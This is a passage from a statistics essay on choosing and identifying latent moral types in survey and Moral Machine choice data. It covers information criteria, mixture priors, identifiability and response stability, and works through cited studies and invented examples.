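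The usual solution is to charge for each extra parameter. In a model with 18 features, such as Kim and colleagues', another type adds 18 moral weights and one share, so 19 parameters. The two most common charges are those of the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p log N

Here L is the maximum likelihood, p the number of parameters, N the sample size and log the natural logarithm. Lower values are better. The extra type has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 19 under AIC and by more than 19/2 × log N under BIC. The BIC threshold is about 87.5 for 10,000 people, or about 112 if each person made 13 choices and we count the 130,000 choices instead. An analyst who counts choices may therefore reject a type that they would have accepted by counting people. Counting people makes more sense in a person-level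 model, because one person's answers are not independent of each other.

Neither threshold is high. A gain of 87.5 spread over 130,000 choices is 0.0007 per choice, enough to raise the typical probability of the option people chose from 0.7500 to 0.7505. The threshold also grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, whereas the total gain from a regularity in the data grows in proportion to the sample size. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, had this problem with 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters had a better AIC than a choice model with 22. BIC would hardly be stricter with so much data, because an extra type would need to gain only about 157, or 0.00001 per decision.

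AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data from the same source, so it tends to keep types that improve prediction only a little. BIC approximates the probability of the data, averaged over all possible parameter values, so we can use it to compare the evidence for different numbers of types. Both derivations assume that every parameter has a definite best value. This assumption fails when the model has too many types, because a type with a share of zero fits equally well with any weights. For mixture models, the two penalties are therefore more like useful conventions than exact results.

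### A selection table from a survey of physicians

Aydogan, Arslan and Teke (2026), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Euthanasia in Türkiye*, asked 250 physicians whether they agreed with, disagreed with or were undecided about each of eleven statements on euthanasia. They used an older kind of latent-class model, without moral weights. Each class has 22 free probabilities, two for each statement, because the three answer probabilities add up to 1. Each class after the first also adds a parameter for its share of the physicians. They report only BIC, but the other columns can be calculated from it if all these parameters were free.

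| Classes | BIC | Log-likelihood | Gain from the last class | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5237.8 | −2494.7 | | 5079.3 |
| 3 | 5208.5 | −2416.5 | 78.1 | 4969.0 |
| 4 | 5280.7 | −2389.1 | 27.4 | 4960.2 |
| 5 | 5359.2 | −2364.9 | 24.2 | 4957.8 |
| 6 | 5446.0 | −2344.8 | 20.1 | 4963.6 |

With 250 people, an added class must raise the log-likelihood by more than 63.5 to lower BIC and by more than 23 to lower AIC. The third class meets both thresholds, the fourth and fifth meet only the AIC threshold, and the sixth meets neither. BIC therefore selects three classes, while AIC would have selected five.

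Aydogan and colleagues used BIC to choose a model with three classes of physicians. The largest class (52%) mostly supports legal euthanasia for terminally ill patients who ask for it, a second (20%) mostly opposes it, and a third (27%) is often undecided. The BIC difference of 29 between the two-class and three-class models corresponds to odds of about two million to one in favour of three classes. But these odds compare only those two models, both of which assume that physicians within a class don't differ at all.

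### Are the types distinct?

AIC and BIC can favour an extra type even if hardly anyone clearly belongs to it. Classification entropy measures how uncertain the memberships are:

EN = −Σ_n Σ_k p_nk log p_nk

Here p_nk is the probability that person n belongs to type k. EN is zero if everybody's type is certain, and reaches its maximum of N log K if everybody is equally likely to belong to each of the K types. For the five people in the earlier EM example, whose probabilities of belonging to type A ranged from 0.006 to 0.995, EN is 1.26. More than half of this comes from the one person whose probability was 0.516.

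Studies often convert EN to a scale from 0 to 1, using 1 − EN / (N log K). They call the result "entropy" too, although a higher value on this scale means less uncertainty. For the five people, the value is 0.64.

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL), which Biernacki, Celeux and Govaert introduced in 2000, combines fit with distinctness. In its common approximate form,

ICL = BIC + 2 EN

and lower is again better. Suppose that a new type raises the log-likelihood of 10,000 people's choices by 120, which lowers BIC by 65. If the new type overlaps with an old one and adds just 0.05 to each person's entropy, ICL rises by 935. BIC would keep the type and ICL would reject it by a wide margin. There is no contradiction, because ICL looks for groups that the data can tell apart. Two real types that behave alike in most dilemmas may count as one.

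Skalski-Bednarz, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations*, report several criteria for choosing the number of types. They gave 927 Canadians a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Latent profile analysis is a latent-class model for continuous scores, in which each type, called a profile, has its own average score on each concern.

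| Profiles | BIC | Sample-size-adjusted BIC | Entropy (0 to 1) | People in smallest profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,589 | 10,557 | | 927 |
| 2 | 9,715 | 9,664 | 0.795 | 173 |
| 3 | 9,270 | 9,181 | 0.821 | 185 |
| 4 | 9,454 | 9,384 | 0.815 | 22 |

The adjusted BIC replaces N with (N + 2)/24, which makes the penalty smaller. With three profiles, both versions of the BIC are lowest and entropy is highest. Skalski-Bednarz and colleagues therefore chose three: "high moralists", who score high on everything, "individuators", who care mainly about care and fairness, and "neutrals", who score low on everything. Earlier studies in New Zealand and the United States had found four. The researchers conjecture that Canadians may have more polarised attitudes.

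There may be a simpler explanation, because the figures in the table are inconsistent. The gap between the two versions of BIC depends only on the sample size and the number of parameters, and is about 3.18 per parameter here. The gaps imply 10, 16, 28 and 22 parameters for one to four profiles. But each additional profile adds five averages and a share, so the counts should be 10, 16, 22 and 28. BIC also rises by 184 between three and four profiles, although six extra parameters can raise it by at most 41, even if they don't improve the fit at all.

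The fit statistics for three and four profiles seem to have been swapped. If so, BIC is lowest for four profiles, and Canada looks much more like New Zealand and the United States. Agreement between the two versions of BIC doesn't rule out such a mistake, because both are calculated from the same likelihood.

### Simulated data and unseen choices

Another approach is to test whether K types are enough. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods with K + 1 and K types. In most models, one could look up how large this difference tends to be by chance, but the standard tables don't apply to mixtures, again because a superfluous type has no definite weights. The bootstrap likelihood-ratio test (BLRT) gets around this by simulation:

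1. Fit the models with K and K + 1 types to the real data and record the improvement.
2. Use the fitted K-type model to simulate several hundred datasets of the same size.
3. Fit both models to each simulated dataset.
4. Count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

If this happens in only 3 of 500 simulations, the K-type model is unlikely to have produced the real data. That doesn't mean K + 1 types are right, because the K-type model may have the correct number of types but the wrong list of features, and an extra type may partly compensate for that error.

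A more direct check is to fit the model to some of the data and see whether an extra type improves its predictions of the rest. The result may depend on which choices we set aside. Setting aside whole people tests how well the types describe the population. Setting aside some of each person's answers, as Kim and colleagues did, tests whether knowing more about a person improves predictions for that person. Setting aside some kinds of dilemma tests whether the weights carry over to new situations. Scoring the predicted probabilities is usually better than counting correct guesses, because an extra type that raises the probability of the choice a person made from 0.6 to 0.8 improves the prediction without changing the guess.

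In their study of language models, Chawla and colleagues divided the 1,225 pairs of items into five groups and predicted all the comparisons in one group from those in the other four. This test is stricter than setting aside comparisons at random, which would let a model predict a comparison from others of the same pair. They compared a single ranking, a single ranking with random choice and a mixture of up to five components. The mixture's advantage was largest for the Moral Machine and for isotopes' half-lives.

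For jokes, the advantage was small or absent, yet five of the seven language models have an effective number of components between 1.6 and 3.5 in that task. A mixture can evidently divide choices into several components without predicting new choices much better. Chawla and colleagues compared only two settings, one component and a maximum of five, so their test can support the claim that there is more than one component but can't establish whether there are three or four.

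### Leaving the number open

Instead of fitting a separate model for each number of types, a Bayesian analysis can treat the number as unknown. The Dirichlet process prior that Choi and Kim used for trajectories does this. When it is people who join the types one after another, the i-th person starts a new type with probability α / (α + i − 1). The concentration parameter, α, determines how readily new types appear. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of types before seeing any choices:

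expected number = Σ_i α / (α + i − 1)

With α = 1, the expected number of types is about 5 for 100 people and 10 for 10,000. With α = 0.1, it is about 2 for 10,000 people.

Chawla and colleagues use the same prior in its stick-breaking form, in which type k takes a random fraction v_k of whatever the earlier types have left:

π_k = v_k × (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − v_(k−1))

For example, breaking off 59% of the stick, then 63% of the rest, and keeping what is left gives the shares of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 in the human data. The fractions broken off average 1 / (1 + α), so a small α makes the first pieces large.

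A mixture of finite mixtures puts a prior on the number of types, K. The model first draws K from a distribution over whole numbers, such as a geometric distribution, and then draws shares for exactly K types (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*). Fitting the model gives a probability for each possible K.

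The two priors represent different beliefs about the population. A mixture of finite mixtures assumes a fixed number of types, which we can estimate better by studying more people. Under a Dirichlet process, the expected number of types grows as more people are studied, though the new types may be rare. The second belief doesn't seem absurd for moral views, since a large enough survey will probably always include somebody with an unusual outlook, but it is a poor starting point for estimating how many types there are.

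### The effective number of types

A type with a share of 1% counts as much as one with 60% if we simply count types. The effective number of types gives less weight to small ones:

effective number = exp(−Σ_k π_k log π_k)

For shares of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, the sum is 0.311 + 0.350 + 0.285 = 0.946, and exp(0.946) is about 2.58. Chawla and colleagues report 2.57 because they average the effective number over their posterior samples instead of calculating it from the average shares.

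If the fit had also included two spurious components with 1% each, and the other three had shrunk in proportion, the count would have jumped from 3 to 5, while the effective number would have risen only to 2.83. However, very different mixtures can have similar effective numbers. Two equal types give 2.0, and one type with 80% plus four with 5% each give 2.2.

The effective number also can't exceed the number of components in the fit, so values near Chawla and colleagues' maximum of five, such as the 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas, don't establish how many types there are. Shares of 25%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 15% would give about 4.88, so the fit is making nearly full use of its five components. The narrow interval of 4.86 to 4.91 reflects only the uncertainty within a five-component model. Allowing ten components would show whether the estimate changes.

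Chawla and colleagues' tests on synthetic data also suggest caution near the limit. They simulated choices from one, two, three or five components, and varied how similar the components were and how often choices were random. The typical error in the estimated scores was 0.01 in an example with one component and 0.31 in an example with five, where the estimated rates of random choice were also too low. The researchers say that recovery is reliable for up to four components, although they don't list four among the numbers they simulated.

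Recovery failed when many components had similar scores. This may be common in ethics, because people with rival outlooks still agree about most dilemmas. The simulations also used the same model to generate and analyse the choices, so they can't show what happens when real choices don't have the form the model assumes.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

Miller and Harrison proved in 2014 that when data come from a finite mixture, the posterior of a Dirichlet process mixture does not converge to the true number of components, even with unlimited data and a model that describes each component correctly. In practice, the fit tends to include small extra components because the prior always makes a few more likely.

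Chaumeny and colleagues tested how much this matters in samples of ordinary size, using simulations and gene-expression data. They found that Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters only to a limited degree, and that mixtures of finite mixtures often gave very similar results. They also cite work showing that the problem can disappear when α is given a prior and estimated from the data. The objection seems fairly minor for Chawla and colleagues' results, because their fit can't have more than five components and small components hardly change the effective number.

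A second, more serious objection applies to both kinds of prior. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that when the real components don't have quite the shape the model assumes, the posterior probability of any particular number of components falls to zero as the data grow, under fairly mild conditions. With more data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures that are ever closer to the true distribution. But if the assumed shape is wrong, a mixture with any fixed number of components, whether three or thirty, can get only so close, so with enough data the posterior shifts to a larger number.

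In their simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted normal distributions to between 50 and 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two normal distributions, the model estimated the right number of distributions. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimated number kept rising with the sample size. It also kept rising when only 1% of the observations came from a Laplace distribution. In data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the model's estimate matched the known number of cell types with a sample of 100 cells, then kept rising as the sample grew.

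Miller and Harrison give a similar warning in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015). They also point out that asking for the true number of components is meaningless if the data don't come from a mixture.

Cai and colleagues' examples involve continuous measurements, and their theorem doesn't carry over directly to choices. If everyone answers the same thirteen two-way dilemmas, there are only 8,192 possible sets of answers, so no mixture needs more than 8,192 types. That limit is too high to help someone decide between three and five types. As with continuous measurements, a larger sample makes it worthwhile to add types that correct smaller and smaller errors in the model.

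Setting a maximum number of components doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. The estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B might arise because its choices don't quite fit the model, but we would also see it if there really were five components.

### How an interaction can look like a type

For moral weights, the most likely error is probably in the utility function. Most of the models discussed so far add up separate contributions from age, legality and so on. Agrawal and colleagues found that Moral Machine visitors don't quite judge this way. Suppose there is a girl on one side and an old woman on the other. If we add a woman to each side, an additive model predicts the same choice, because the two additions cancel. Visitors treated the two dilemmas alike when the girl's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. But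 when the girl's side was crossing on red, they spared the girl and the woman together less often than the girl alone.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this in a new experiment. Three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, and they found no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted none. They suggest that people don't hold children responsible for breaking the law. This is a statistical interaction, meaning the effect of legality depends on age.

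An invented example shows how such an interaction can create types. Suppose everybody has the same weights. When choosing between two adults, people give a weight of 1 to crossing legally, so they save the adult who is doing so with probability 0.73. When choosing between a child and an old person, they favour the child with a weight of 2, so they save the child with probability 0.88. They don't count crossing on red against children, so this probability is still 0.88 when the child is crossing illegally and the old person is crossing legally.

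An additive model with a single type can't reproduce these three figures. If legality has a weight of 1 and youth a weight of 2, it predicts that people save the jaywalking child with probability 0.73. But an additive model with two types can match the figures almost perfectly. Both types give legality a weight of 1. One has 88% of the population and a very large weight on youth, and the other has 12% and an equally large weight on old age. Legality then makes no difference in dilemmas about a child and an old person, because age always decides them. The fitted model therefore includes a minority that sacrifices children, although everybody in the population favours them.

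Linking each person's answers gives some protection against finding types that aren't real. If everybody has the same weights, a person saves the child in both of the dilemmas about a child and an old person with probability 0.88², or 0.78. If the two types are real, the probability is 0.88. In the first case, too few people would answer consistently to fit such extreme types, so a person-level model would be less likely to adopt them. A comparison-level mixture fitted to vote totals lacks this protection.

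Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem differently, by treating a child crossing on red as a separate item that can have any score. But their model still assumes that a character's score within a component doesn't depend on the opponent. Agrawal and colleagues found exceptions to this as well. For example, visitors gave people extra priority over animals but gave criminals little of it. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people.

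Such effects are large compared with the penalties for an extra type. When Agrawal and colleagues added two-way and three-way interactions to their model, its AIC, apparently measured per decision, fell from 1.019 to 0.999. This is a log-likelihood gain of about 0.01 per decision, which would total about 1,300 over 130,000 choices, or about fifteen times the BIC threshold of 87.5. An extra type that captured even a tenth of this gain would pass the threshold.

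### Checking whether a type is an artefact

Researchers can respond to these objections by checking that the types are stable. They can fit the model to two random halves of the sample and see whether the same types appear in both. In a Bayesian analysis, they can also record how often any two people fall in the same type across the posterior samples. Chaumeny and colleagues describe how to turn these frequencies into a single grouping, for instance by choosing the one that differs least from them. Label switching doesn't affect the frequencies, because they depend only on whether two people are in the same type.

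These checks can expose types that result from chance or a poor starting point. They are less useful for detecting a misspecified model, because it will produce the same artefact in both halves of the sample. Fitting the model to increasingly large samples, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people, is more informative. If new types keep appearing as the sample grows, the model may be misspecified, although a larger sample also makes it easier to detect rare types that really exist.

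The second reply is to improve the utility function before adding types. Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on the same decisions and looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from those of their choice model. Comparing the choice model with the raw data was less helpful. In the dilemma where those two differed most, 99% of 649 visitors apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but only 11% to 26% did so in 44 similar dilemmas, so the researchers treated the 99% as noise. They added features wherever the comparison with the network revealed a systematic error, which raised the choice model's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

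However, the network was trained on everybody's choices together, so its results can't show whether individuals have an interaction in their own judgments or whether it appears only in the pooled data. Differences between types of people can also look like an interaction. In the example with the jaywalking child, if 88% of people always save the child and 12% always save the old person, a pooled model will find an interaction between age and legality that nobody has. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to fit interactions and types together, using data that link each person's answers.

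The third reply is to report the results for several values of K. Readers of the physicians' survey, for example, could then see whether the fourth and fifth classes divide the supporters of euthanasia or the undecided. If the models with three, four and five classes all included a class of firm opponents with about a fifth of the sample, the evidence for that class would not depend on the choice between AIC and BIC. Aydogan and colleagues give the BIC of all five models but describe the classes of only one.

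## Can a short record of choices reveal a person's type?

Even if researchers knew which types exist, they could still be wrong about which one a particular person belongs to. Suppose half the people in a population each spare the young with probability 0.7, and the other half with probability 0.3. A guess at someone's type based on one answer about age will be wrong 30% of the time. A second answer doesn't help, because the two answers often conflict and leave both types equally likely. The error rate falls to 22% after three answers and to 6% after thirteen, but surveying more people would not lower it.

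Estimating the types and their shares of the population is a separate problem from identifying one person's type. Studying more people helps with it, provided that the data can distinguish the possible populations at all. Statisticians call a property of the population identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data, given an unlimited number of people. Whether the types are identifiable depends largely on how many answers each person gives and on what the questions allow them to express.

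### One, two or three answers

The table shows three populations in which people choose between a young and an old person.

| Population | Young spared in one choice | In both of two choices | In all three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young with probability 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Half do so with probability 0.7, half with 0.3 | 50% | 29% | 18.5% |
| One fifth do so with probability 0.9, four fifths with 0.4 | 50% | 29% | 19.7% |

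The three populations look identical if each person answers only once. Two answers per person distinguish the indifferent population from the two divided ones, but it takes a third to distinguish the evenly split population from the one with a small, firm minority. In general, recovering K types from repeated answers to the same two-way question requires at least 2K − 1 answers per person, so three types need five.

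A Moral Machine session has only two dilemmas for each contrast. Finding three or more types in such data therefore depends partly on how the dilemmas vary and on the assumption that the effects of different features are additive.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a formula for what a second answer contributes. Let m be a person's probability of sparing the young minus their probability of sparing the old, and let τ be the variance of m across people, which measures lasting disagreement. Then

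P(two people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ/2

In the evenly divided population, m is 0.4 or −0.4, so τ is 0.16. Two people disagree 50% of the time and one person contradicts themselves 42% of the time, which gives the predicted difference of 0.08. The population with the firm minority has the same τ, so pairs of answers show how much people differ, but not whether they form two equal groups.

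### Choosing among three options

Varying the dilemmas is not enough to reveal people's types if each person answers only one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this for the logit choice model in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using an example in which half of the people have moral weights w and the other half have the opposite weights, −w. Because the logit curve is symmetric, each option in every two-way dilemma is chosen 50% of the time. The same would happen if all the weights were twice as large, or if everybody tossed a coin.

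A choice among three options can distinguish a divided population from one that chooses at random. Suppose that only one of a child, an adult and an old person can survive, and that they score 1, 0 and −1 on youth. People with a weight of 2 on youth save the child with probability 0.87, the adult with 0.12 and the old person with 0.02. For people with a weight of −2, the probabilities for the child and the old person are swapped. If the population is evenly divided between these two groups, the adult survives in only 12% of cases, because neither group favours the middle option. If everyone chooses at random, the adult survives in 33%.

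Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012. It says that one choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and four conditions:

- There are at least three options.
- The options' features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- The options a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.

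A random generator of dilemmas would satisfy the third condition. The second is harder to meet, because a car can only hold a whole number of children. The theorem also concerns the population rather than individuals. In the example, someone who saves the adult is equally likely to belong to either half.

Binary choices can also work if each person makes many of them. Determining one person's weights requires comparisons that vary in at least as many independent ways as there are features, and it requires knowing the person's choice probability in each comparison. A Moral Machine session provides far less information than this. A latent-class model can use shorter records only by assuming that people of the same type have the same weights.

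Chidambaram and colleagues compared two options with three on simulated users, each with one of three personalities, who chose phrases that suited them. Two of the personalities, with 30% of users each, were exact opposites. Every user made one choice, and a version of EM sorted the users into groups and trained a language model for each group. With two options, the best models for the opposite personalities predicted 52% and 55% of choices. With three options, both figures were 58%. Models trained on the correct personalities reached 76% and 77%. For the remaining personality, the third option slightly reduced accuracy, from 65% to 63%. A third option thus makes recovery possible in principle, but most of the practical difficulty seems to remain.

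### Different priorities or different care?

In the logit choice model, no number of choices can distinguish strong concerns from high choice consistency, because doubling all of a person's weights has exactly the same effect as doubling their consistency.

A latent-class model can produce types that differ only in how carefully people answer. Suppose everyone cares twice as much about youth as about lawfulness. Careful people have fitted weights of 2 and 1, so they spare the young with probability 0.88 and the law-abiding with probability 0.73. For careless people, whose fitted weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.56. The model will find two types here. Both have the same priorities, but a researcher could easily describe the careless type as morally indifferent.

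If two types differ only in how consistently people answer, the ratios between their weights are the same, so comparing ratios is a good first check. In the British study of healthcare priorities, two classes shared the whole sample's preferences but held them more strongly, as we would expect if their members simply answered more consistently. Another remedy is to rescale each person's or type's weights to the same overall length. But when the weights are close to zero, as in the near-random class of the Australian triage study, rescaling mostly magnifies estimation error.

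### A test on an invented population

Real people's true types are unknown, so researchers often test their methods on simulated people, whose types are known. Nowak (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *AllotNet*, using a model of how people distribute humanitarian aid. The model is meant for Allot, an online study in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about whom to help with a budget too small to help everyone. Each option has scores on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that they don't influence participants.

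Nowak invented eight types, each with its own criteria weights, choice consistency and habits, such as how carefully people answer and how often they skip a question. Five regions contain the types in different proportions. Nowak also added cultural differences between regions, favouritism towards certain groups of recipients, and a bias towards people like oneself that is concentrated in a minority. The simulation produced 5.6 million sessions with 104 million answers.

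AllotNet is a mixture-of-experts model with eight sets of weights, called experts. A small neural network, called the gate, determines how much each expert counts for a given participant. The gate's inputs include the participant's country, language, device, answers to introductory questions, average decision time and share of skipped questions, but not which recipients the participant chose to help.

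The model recovered the exact order of importance of the seven criteria in the population as a whole. Its assignment of sessions to types had an adjusted Rand index of 0.671, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. All sixteen checks Nowak specified in advance passed, but the check on this index required only 0.25. Nowak acknowledges that two others were weaker than their titles suggest.

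The score of 0.671 may overstate how well the choices alone revealed the types. In the simulation, people's habits and introductory answers also depend on their type, and the gate uses both. It may therefore identify a type by how quickly its members answer rather than by whom they help. Real moral types, if they exist, might not differ in these ways.

AllotNet also makes little use of the agreement between a person's answers. It is trained as if those answers were independent given the gate's inputs, and it averages the experts' weights before calculating a probability. If the gate splits evenly between a weight of +2 and a weight of −2, the average is zero and the model predicts indifference. A latent-class model would predict that the person has one of two firm opinions, and the person's next few answers would show which.

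The invented population also suits the model because it has eight types, matching the model's eight experts, and because the simulated people mostly choose by adding up weighted criteria with the kind of random error that the logit model assumes. The model has no separate parameter for consistency, so differences in consistency can only appear as larger or smaller weights. The test shows that the method can find a structure it was built to find when it has about a hundred million answers, but not whether real people have eight types, or any types. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data, and the study's records so far come from 12 people who were testing the website. For a real study of the expected size, Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with a hierarchical Bayesian model.

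### Do people give the same answer twice?

A person can only be assigned to a type if their priorities last longer than one session. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in sessions on up to ten days over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their characteristics in a new order. The first study described patients by the years they stood to gain, their children, their drinking and their criminal record. The second used years gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, future working hours and obesity. The analysis covers participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

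Boerstler and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match their more frequent answer, so it can't be lower than 50%. In three scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, stability was about 99%. In the three most divisive scenarios of the second study, it was 86% to 88% and varied widely between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time in all six scenarios.

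In one of these scenarios, opinion was split 53% to 47% and average stability was 86%. With that split, two people chosen at random would disagree about half the time. We can estimate from the average stability and its spread that one person's answers on two occasions would differ about 20% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues' formula then gives a τ of about 0.6, where 1 would mean that everyone had a fixed opinion. So most of the disagreement about this scenario lasted at least two weeks, which is encouraging for anyone looking for types.

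The evidence about whole sets of priorities is weaker. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, logistic models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. The true difference is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Sixty choices are evidently too few to describe a person's judgments precisely, and a Moral Machine session has only thirteen.

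In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people and eight patient characteristics. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, 12 of which were six scenarios shown twice each. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12).

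Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each kind of stability.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Rely on fewer and fewer characteristics |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but start with more characteristics |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Use many characteristics throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Use many characteristics, with the largest shifts in their importance |

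These groups are not moral types, because dividing a sample at its medians produces them whether or not people fall into kinds. It is also unclear how many participants in the last group really changed their priorities. Someone who answers inconsistently will get different estimated weights in every session, even if their true weights stay the same. The measure of change is a running total of squared differences, so it can only rise from session to session.

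It is also unclear why some people came to rely on fewer characteristics. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes of the first kind and ignore those of the second, but they acknowledge that choices alone don't reveal which kind occurred.

Instability makes people harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each participant's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both respects than for the group that was stable in both. For the first group, errors also tended to increase with time since training. A membership probability of 0.95 from a single session may therefore describe a person's priorities that day better than their priorities a week later.

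Some of the instability arose because people changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. In the divisive scenarios, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the distance between the two patients' scores. They had rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, so this result doesn't merely reflect the larger weights of consistent people. Keswani and colleagues found a similar link but don't describe rescaling the weights, so differences in consistency may account for part of it.

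### People who want equal treatment

A record can also mislead when none of the available answers matches a person's real view. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised this objection to the Moral Machine in 2020. Someone who believes that a car should not distinguish between men and women, or between executives and homeless people, cannot say so when every answer saves one and kills the other. Bigman and Gray argued that many people would choose equal treatment if they could, and that forced choices make people look more willing to rank lives than they are.

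Saravanan and colleagues' model shows why more data of the same kind can't answer this objection. They let α be the share of responses that would be neither option if people were free to abstain, and assume that people who would abstain pick either option with equal probability when forced to choose. A 50% choice rate is then compatible with three different populations: one in which everyone is undecided between the options, one in which two equal groups consistently choose opposite options, and one in which everyone rejects the choice. Repeated answers can reveal the two groups, but only an option to abstain can distinguish people who reject the choice from people who are undecided.

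Suppose that 80% of people want equal treatment and toss a coin, while 20% always save the young. The young then survive 60% of the time, which looks like a mild general preference for saving them. A latent-class model with several answers from each person could identify the 20%, but it would describe everyone else as choosing at random, with no moral weights. The problem is harder if people who want equal treatment don't toss a coin. If they tend to let the car stay on course, for example, their answers will look like a preference for inaction.

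The Moral Machine team replied with data from sliders on their website, which let visitors express indifference to a consideration. These data are directly relevant to the objection because the sliders didn't force anybody to take a side. But a slider in the neutral position can mean that a person wants equal treatment on principle or that they have never thought about it. Stating a general attitude is also different from deciding a case, as the near-random class in the Australian triage study showed by giving conflicting answers about lotteries.

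Allot's participants can sometimes split the budget or refuse to choose. This should make it easier to recognise people who object to ranking recipients, but Nowak's simulation doesn't test this, because its simulated people split the budget only when two options are almost equally attractive to them, never on principle.

### What response times can add

Response times provide information about strength of preference that a single choice does not. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions between two options, evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. If v is the average speed at which evidence for the preferred option builds up, a is the threshold and the fluctuations have a standard size, then

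P(preferred option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. Suppose one person has v = 1 and a = 1, and another has v = 0.5 and a = 2. Both choose their preferred option with probability 0.88, so a logit model would give them the same weight. But the first takes 0.76 units of time on average and the second 3.05. The second person has a weaker preference and makes up for it by deliberating longer.

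Response times remove only part of the confusion between strong preferences and consistent choices. If v, a and the size of the fluctuations all double, the predicted choices and response times stay the same. Response times can therefore separate strength of preference from caution, but they can't distinguish a strong preference in a distracted person from a weak one in a focused person.

Response times can also help when each person answers only once. A population of indifferent people and one split between two opposed camps, with logit weights of +2 and −2, can both have a choice rate of 50%. But with a threshold of 1, the indifferent people take 1 unit of time on average and the divided population takes 0.76. This works only if the thresholds are known or the same for everyone, an assumption Echenique and colleagues need to recover average preferences.

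Kim and colleagues found that people decide faster when their estimated weights clearly favour one option, which fits this account. The kidney studies fit it too. In the three divisive scenarios, participants took 9.1 to 10.0 seconds on average when they gave their usual answer and 11.4 to 13.7 seconds when they departed from it. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability where people took longer.

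People without clear priorities can also answer quickly. Participants whose answers and session models were both unstable responded faster than those with only unstable answers, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that the faster group deliberated less. A single quick answer could come from someone with a firm conviction or from someone who barely read the question. Asking the same question again a few days later would help to tell them apart.

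## Do people fall into types or vary by degree?

If researchers could ask everyone thousands of questions, they could estimate each person's moral weights almost exactly and plot each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A latent-class model with three types predicts that every point will fall at one of three locations. A normal hierarchical model predicts a single cloud, densest in the middle. Both models may well be wrong, but in practice each person answers so few questions that data from either kind of population can look like data from the other.

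### Three types that don't exist

Suppose that people's weights on sparing the young vary smoothly, following a logistic distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is a bell curve much like the normal distribution, but it makes the arithmetic exact because people's probabilities of sparing the young are then spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each person answers the same age dilemma five times, a sixth of people will spare the young every time, a sixth will never do so, and a sixth will fall at each count from one to four.

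A latent-class model can reproduce these records perfectly with three types.

| Type | Share | Probability of sparing the young | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the old | 28% | 0.11 | −2.1 |
| Indifferent | 44% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Favours the young | 28% | 0.89 | +2.1 |

This population has no types, but surveying more people would never show that the three-type model is wrong, because its predictions are identical to those of a model in which people vary smoothly. As the previous section explained, recovering three types takes at least five answers to the same question from each person. The same mathematics implies that with only five answers each, three types can match the predictions of any smooth distribution.

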